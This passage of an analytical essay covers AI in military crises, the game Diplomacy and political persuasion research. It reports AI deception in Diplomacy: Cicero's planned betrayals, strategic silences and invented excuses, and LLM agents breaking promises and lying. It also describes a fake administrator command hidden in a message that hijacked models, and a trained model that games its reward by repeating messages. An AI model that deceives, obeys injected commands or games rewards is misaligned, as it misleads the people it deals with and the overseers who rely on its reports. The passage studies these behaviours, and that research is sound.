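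Jamming also gives armies a reason to remove people from decisions. Scharre points out that a military may want robots that can keep fighting when they lose contact with their controllers. Trading firms automate decisions because people are slow, but an army might let a machine decide even when there is plenty of time, because the operator can no longer reach it.

Battlefield success is also a poor measure of victory. Weisiger notes that the United States had ample military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but still could not impose the governments it wanted. A system that maximised territory or enemy losses could do well by that measure while its country failed to achieve its war aims.

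If Weisiger is right and governments believe it, they have less reason to strike first or to rush AI into service. But Weisiger accepts that military AI could be destabilising if leaders expect it to have a more immediate effect than it really would.

### Agreements without a referee

Rivals have long found ways to reduce the risk of accidental war without anyone to enforce the rules. The best known is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American planes in the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship, so that the Soviets would not think they were joining the war. In the payoff table, such a message raises *p*, the probability each side assigns to the other holding back.

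A hotline is useful only if the other side answers and the caller is willing to tell the truth. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Accidents occurred in 18 of Payne's 21 games, and the software prompted the models to consider revealing them, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. The opponents generally treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. If software is going to manage the first minutes of a crisis, its designers will have to decide in advance when it should disclose an accident.

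The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 covered how American and Soviet warships behaved before a crisis. The ships had been following each other closely, and some had collided. The two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement had no court or penalties, but each captain could see whether the other was complying, and neither navy gained much from a collision.

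It did not settle the underlying disputes. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because the two countries disagreed about the right to sail there. But the ships did not fire on each other.

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was easy to make, since neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine. But it is hard to verify, because no outsider can see how much a leader relies on software, and it doesn't cover conventional weapons.

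At a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States went further and agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The article notes that the Chinese statement gave few details. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also reports the channel, citing the White House's account.

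After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 statement, which was limited to nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

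The word "major" leaves out the incidents most likely to start a flash war, such as a border drone firing in self-defence. Rules like those of 1972 would suit these incidents better. Two countries could agree that their drones will stay at least a mile apart and never lock a targeting radar on each other. Software can check both conditions before it acts, and the other side's sensors can detect most violations. The 1972 agreement relied on captains' judgement and set no fixed distance, so negotiators would have to agree on one.

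## Persuasion: the board game Diplomacy and election politics

A rule that keeps two countries' drones a mile apart is workable because software can measure the distance between them. But the people who negotiate such a rule use language, and nobody can list in advance everything they might say or measure how misleading it is. Language therefore allows a much wider range of actions than the orders a trader can send to an exchange. Researchers have tested how AI systems use language in the board game Diplomacy, where talk leads to moves that software can check, and in experiments on people's political opinions, which involve no such moves.

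### A game of alliances

Diplomacy has seven players, each in charge of a European power shortly before the First World War. They compete for territories called supply centres, and whoever holds more than half of them wins. Each turn, the players first negotiate in private, though no rule makes them keep their promises. They then write orders for their armies and fleets in secret and reveal them all at once.

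Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) explains that a player can order a unit to stay put, move, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across the sea. Every unit has a strength of 1, each supporting unit adds 1, and the stronger side wins. If a French army attacks a German army in Belgium alone, it fails because the strengths are equal. If an English fleet supports the attack, France has 2 against 1 and takes Belgium. So France and Germany both have reason to seek England's support, and England has reason to promise it to both.

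Players may say anything, but only orders change the board. Diplomacy is a bounded contest with unlimited talk attached.

### How Cicero planned and talked

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy at the level of strong human players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero combined a planner with a small language model for dialogue, which Meta trained on messages from about 40,000 online games. The planner guided the language model's messages by giving it an *intent*, a set of planned orders for Cicero and the player it was addressing. If the intent was for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, the language model would ask Italy for that support.

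To choose orders, the planner had to predict what the other players would do. It combined what people usually do in such a position, after such a conversation, with what would benefit the player. In simplified form, it gave each possible action *a* a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would choose the action, *Q*(*a*) is the action's value to the player, and a larger λ gives more weight to human habits. Suppose England has promised to retreat. People who write such messages retreat 80 per cent of the time and attack 20 per cent of the time, but attacking is worth 1 point more. The predicted chance of an attack is 23 per cent when λ is 5 and 65 per cent when λ is 0.5. Cicero therefore needed no separate system for detecting lies, because its planner gave a promise less weight when breaking it would benefit the player who made it.

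Before Cicero sent a message, filters removed nonsense and anything that contradicted Cicero's plan. Another filter removed messages that would hurt its prospects, such as a warning to the player it was about to attack.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. An even split among seven players would be 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. The players did not know that one of their opponents was a machine.

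### What won the games

Cicero supports the idea that narrow systems are enough to compete. It beat most people at Diplomacy, a game about relationships, even though it did not model how a message might affect a relationship over several turns. One component wrote its messages and another chose its orders, and neither had any goal outside the game.

Later evidence suggests that Cicero won mostly through its orders. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other places. Cicero won 20 games, but it filled 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. The supply centre counts are better evidence. As Austria, Cicero averaged 7.9 centres at the end of the game, and people averaged 1.0.

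Talk contributed little to this. In another 180 games, played only by copies of Cicero, three of the seven copies could send messages. The most useful kind of message was worth about 0.2 extra supply centres, which could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured persuasion directly. They recorded each player's planned orders before the negotiation and counted an attempt as successful if the player switched to an order someone had suggested. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9 per cent of its attempts. These players knew they might be talking to a machine, which probably made them warier than the players of 2022. They also admitted to lying in about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero (273 of 5,151) and 2 per cent of their messages to one another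 (45 of 2,276).

The lesson about narrow systems holds in Diplomacy partly because the game has a list of legal orders and a running count of supply centres, which suit a planning algorithm. Negotiations over a peace treaty or a coalition government have no such list or count.

### Whether Cicero deceived its allies

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *AI Deception* after reading transcripts of the games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had planned the attack before it made the promise, so this was not a later change of mind.

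*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a more detailed account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. He says that its messages generally matched its plans. When Cicero was about to betray someone, the language model produced honest messages about the attack, the filter rejected them all because they would hurt Cicero, and the victim heard nothing. On the next turn, Cicero often apologised to an annoyed ally for not having seen a message in time. This excuse was common in the training data because people often write it after a silence. It worked well as long as Cicero did not use it twice on the same player.

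Both accounts can be right because Cicero's honesty controls had gaps. The controls tied messages to the orders Cicero planned for the current turn, but promises about later turns came from a model that imitated people. The controls also did not cover statements about anything other than orders. For example, after a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

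Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did. Their software flagged a broken commitment in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5 per cent of people's messages to one another, though about half of these flags were false alarms. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something else, whether or not the system intends it. By that definition Cicero did deceive, even if it lied less than its opponents. Silence can also count as deception under this definition, since a player who hears nothing from an ally may wrongly assume that all is well.

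An AI system can mislead Diplomacy players even without language. Meta also built Diplodocus, which plays a version of the game without messages. Zijlstra recalls a game in which it moved into his territory and then repeatedly ordered its units to support his. The support had no military use but looked like an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. It had misled him using only moves the game permits, much as Navinder Sarao's spoof orders misled other traders in the futures market.

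### General-purpose models at the board

Language models no longer need special training to play Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) wrote software that describes the board in text, lists the legal orders and gives each model a private diary. They tested each model as France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Scores combined the years survived, the supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with an average of 41.2, and Google's Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4. Models that people rated more highly as chatbots tended to do better, which suggests that broad ability helps.

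The models' results also depended on their instructions. Mistral-Small, another small model, initially ordered its units to stay put 59 per cent of the time, which wastes turns. After the researchers told it emphatically to attack, that share fell to 24 per cent. Similar instructions raised Devstral-Small's record as France from three wins in ten games to nine in ten. A model may therefore score poorly only because nobody has found the right instructions for it. The games had no human players, so a high score doesn't show that a model could beat people.

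Two copies of another language model judged whether four of the models kept their promises. The models broke between 35 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51 per cent (Kimi K2) of their promises. They usually kept promises to stay neutral and usually broke promises to support an ally's unit. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as strategy, but models get support orders wrong more often than any other kind, so some of the broken promises may have been failed attempts to help. These percentages can't be compared with Cicero's, which are shares of all messages, not of promises.

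In a separate test, the researchers set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Mistral-Small played the other powers. Lies succeeded in 11 per cent of cases, and appeals to reason or fairness rarely did. A message to a language model can also work as a cyberattack, and a fake administrator's command hidden in a diplomatic message succeeded in 31 per cent of cases and shifted loyalties more than twice as far as the best ordinary approach.

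Training can also produce unexpected behaviour. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model by rewarding it during games with 1 point for each supply centre it gained and 0.02 points for each message it sent while negotiating. Fifty messages therefore earned as much as gaining a centre (leaving aside a small bonus for holding extra centres), and they were much easier to produce. The model learned to send the same message again and again. Messages are easy to count, and their number may be a fair proxy for how much a person negotiates, but it stops being one when a program is rewarded for each message. The model also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no points.

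### Persuading 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no such conversation.

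The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Someone who moves from 30 to 42 still disagrees, so the figure is not the percentage of people who changed sides. The effect was 40 to 50 per cent larger than that of a written message from the same model, and between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained a month later.

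The table shows what made the models more persuasive and what happened to the share of their claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate. Both columns are in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in training | +1.6 | Higher, where later training was the same |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Software picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
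| Further training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Information about the person | +0.4 | Not reported |

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people feared most, made little difference. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Instructing them to use facts worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and the number of checkable claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Combining everything that worked raised the estimated effect to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. With this combination, nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

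The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness did not rise. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model runs out of accurate facts when it has to produce 25 in nine minutes.

The third row of the table matters most for the dispute over narrow systems. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, and used it to choose among replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The second model only scores replies, so it is a service in Drexler's sense. The result also means that a campaign does not need a leading company's model or permission to be this persuasive.

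*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and the AI was more persuasive. Text suits AI because it can produce facts instantly, and debaters might do better in person.

### From experiments to campaigns

Other experiments tested whether AI could change people's views of candidates in real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, describes how, before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers ran similar tests around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the conversations moved people towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But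 the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

One reason for doubt is that people often change their opinions without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this by measuring whether people signed real petitions after talking to an AI, and found sizeable effects. Signing a petition takes less effort than voting, but it is closer to voting than rating an opinion on a scale is.

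A bigger obstacle is getting people to talk to a campaign's chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbot conversations of up to 500 seconds with human video messages of 30 to 60 seconds. Voters may watch a short video, but few will discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot for eight minutes unless they are paid. Suppose a campaign texts 50,000 people and 2 per cent of them, or 1,000 people, have a long conversation. If that changes one in 20 of their votes, the campaign gains 50 votes. If 40 per cent of the effect remains by election day, it gains 20.

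Voters may also resent a campaign's attempt to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in Britain and America, when asked to imagine that a campaign had contacted them, penalized it for trying to persuade them and separately for using AI. A campaign that hid its use of AI would avoid the penalty for using it until someone found out.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange texts with the public. None of these experiments measured how many votes such texts change. They show that a conversation can shift opinions, but not how many voters will have such a conversation. General-purpose chatbots may matter more than campaign bots, because hundreds of millions of people already use them every week without a campaign having to attract them, and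 some ask about politics. If a popular model is biased or wrong about a candidate, it can mislead many voters in the same direction. Similarly, in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, agents that ran on one model all sold on the same false headline.

### A count that comes too late

An election looks more like a market than a war does, because it has published rules and a final count. But a trading program's profit or loss is known after every trade, while a campaign may wait years for a single result. Because ballots are secret, that result does not show which message won which vote. Losers may also reject the count. Donald Trump never accepted his defeat in 2020, although courts dismissed nearly all of the lawsuits that he and his allies brought.

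Campaigns therefore use proxies that arrive sooner, such as attention, donations and polls. Suppose a program chooses which of two videos to promote, and the campaign rewards the program for views. The table shows the effects each video would have.

| | Views | Supporters who decide to vote | Opponents who decide to vote | Change in the candidate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Angry video** | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | −3,000 |
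| **Dull video** | 200,000 | 1,500 | 0 | +1,500 |

The program promotes the angry video because it scores five times as high on the only measure the program has. The campaign can see the first column within hours but may never learn the rest. A trading firm that made the same kind of mistake would usually notice it in its accounts.

Hard limits are of some use even when AI systems act through language. Software can cap how many messages a voter receives, just as a broker caps orders. It can also check facts before a message is sent. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a model's accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Made-up claims did not help to persuade, so such a check might make a campaign only slightly less persuasive. But true statements and omissions can still mislead, as Cicero's silences did, and anyone running a small model on a laptop can leave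 the check out.

### Divided referees and changing rules

No single authority oversees an election. Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him of all charges in 2025. Both decisions came too late to affect the primary. Online platforms can act faster by removing accounts, but they are businesses that profit from attention and have to deal with whichever party wins.

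Courts can annul an election, but doing so is very disruptive. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, four days after confirming the result, following intelligence reports of a covert online campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The country voted again in May 2025, after the authorities had barred Georgescu from standing. When the London Metal Exchange annulled a morning's nickel trades, it could restore every trader's position from the night before, but a court that orders a new vote can't restore the opinions voters held before the campaign.

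Winning also gives a party power over the rules of the next contest. Suppose a state has 100 voters in five districts of 20, and a party has 45 supporters, nine in each district. The party wins no seats. To win three of the five seats by persuasion, it must convert two voters in each of three districts. If it controls the legislature, it can instead win three seats without changing anyone's mind, by redrawing the map so that three districts contain 11 of its supporters each and the other two contain six each.

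Diplomacy players can lie to one another but can't change the board, while political parties can sometimes redraw the districts in which they compete. In August 2025 Texas Republicans redrew the state's congressional districts to gain up to five seats, and in November California's voters approved a map that could give Democrats about as many. A persuasion system that had learned where to find swing voters on the old maps would have targeted the wrong districts.
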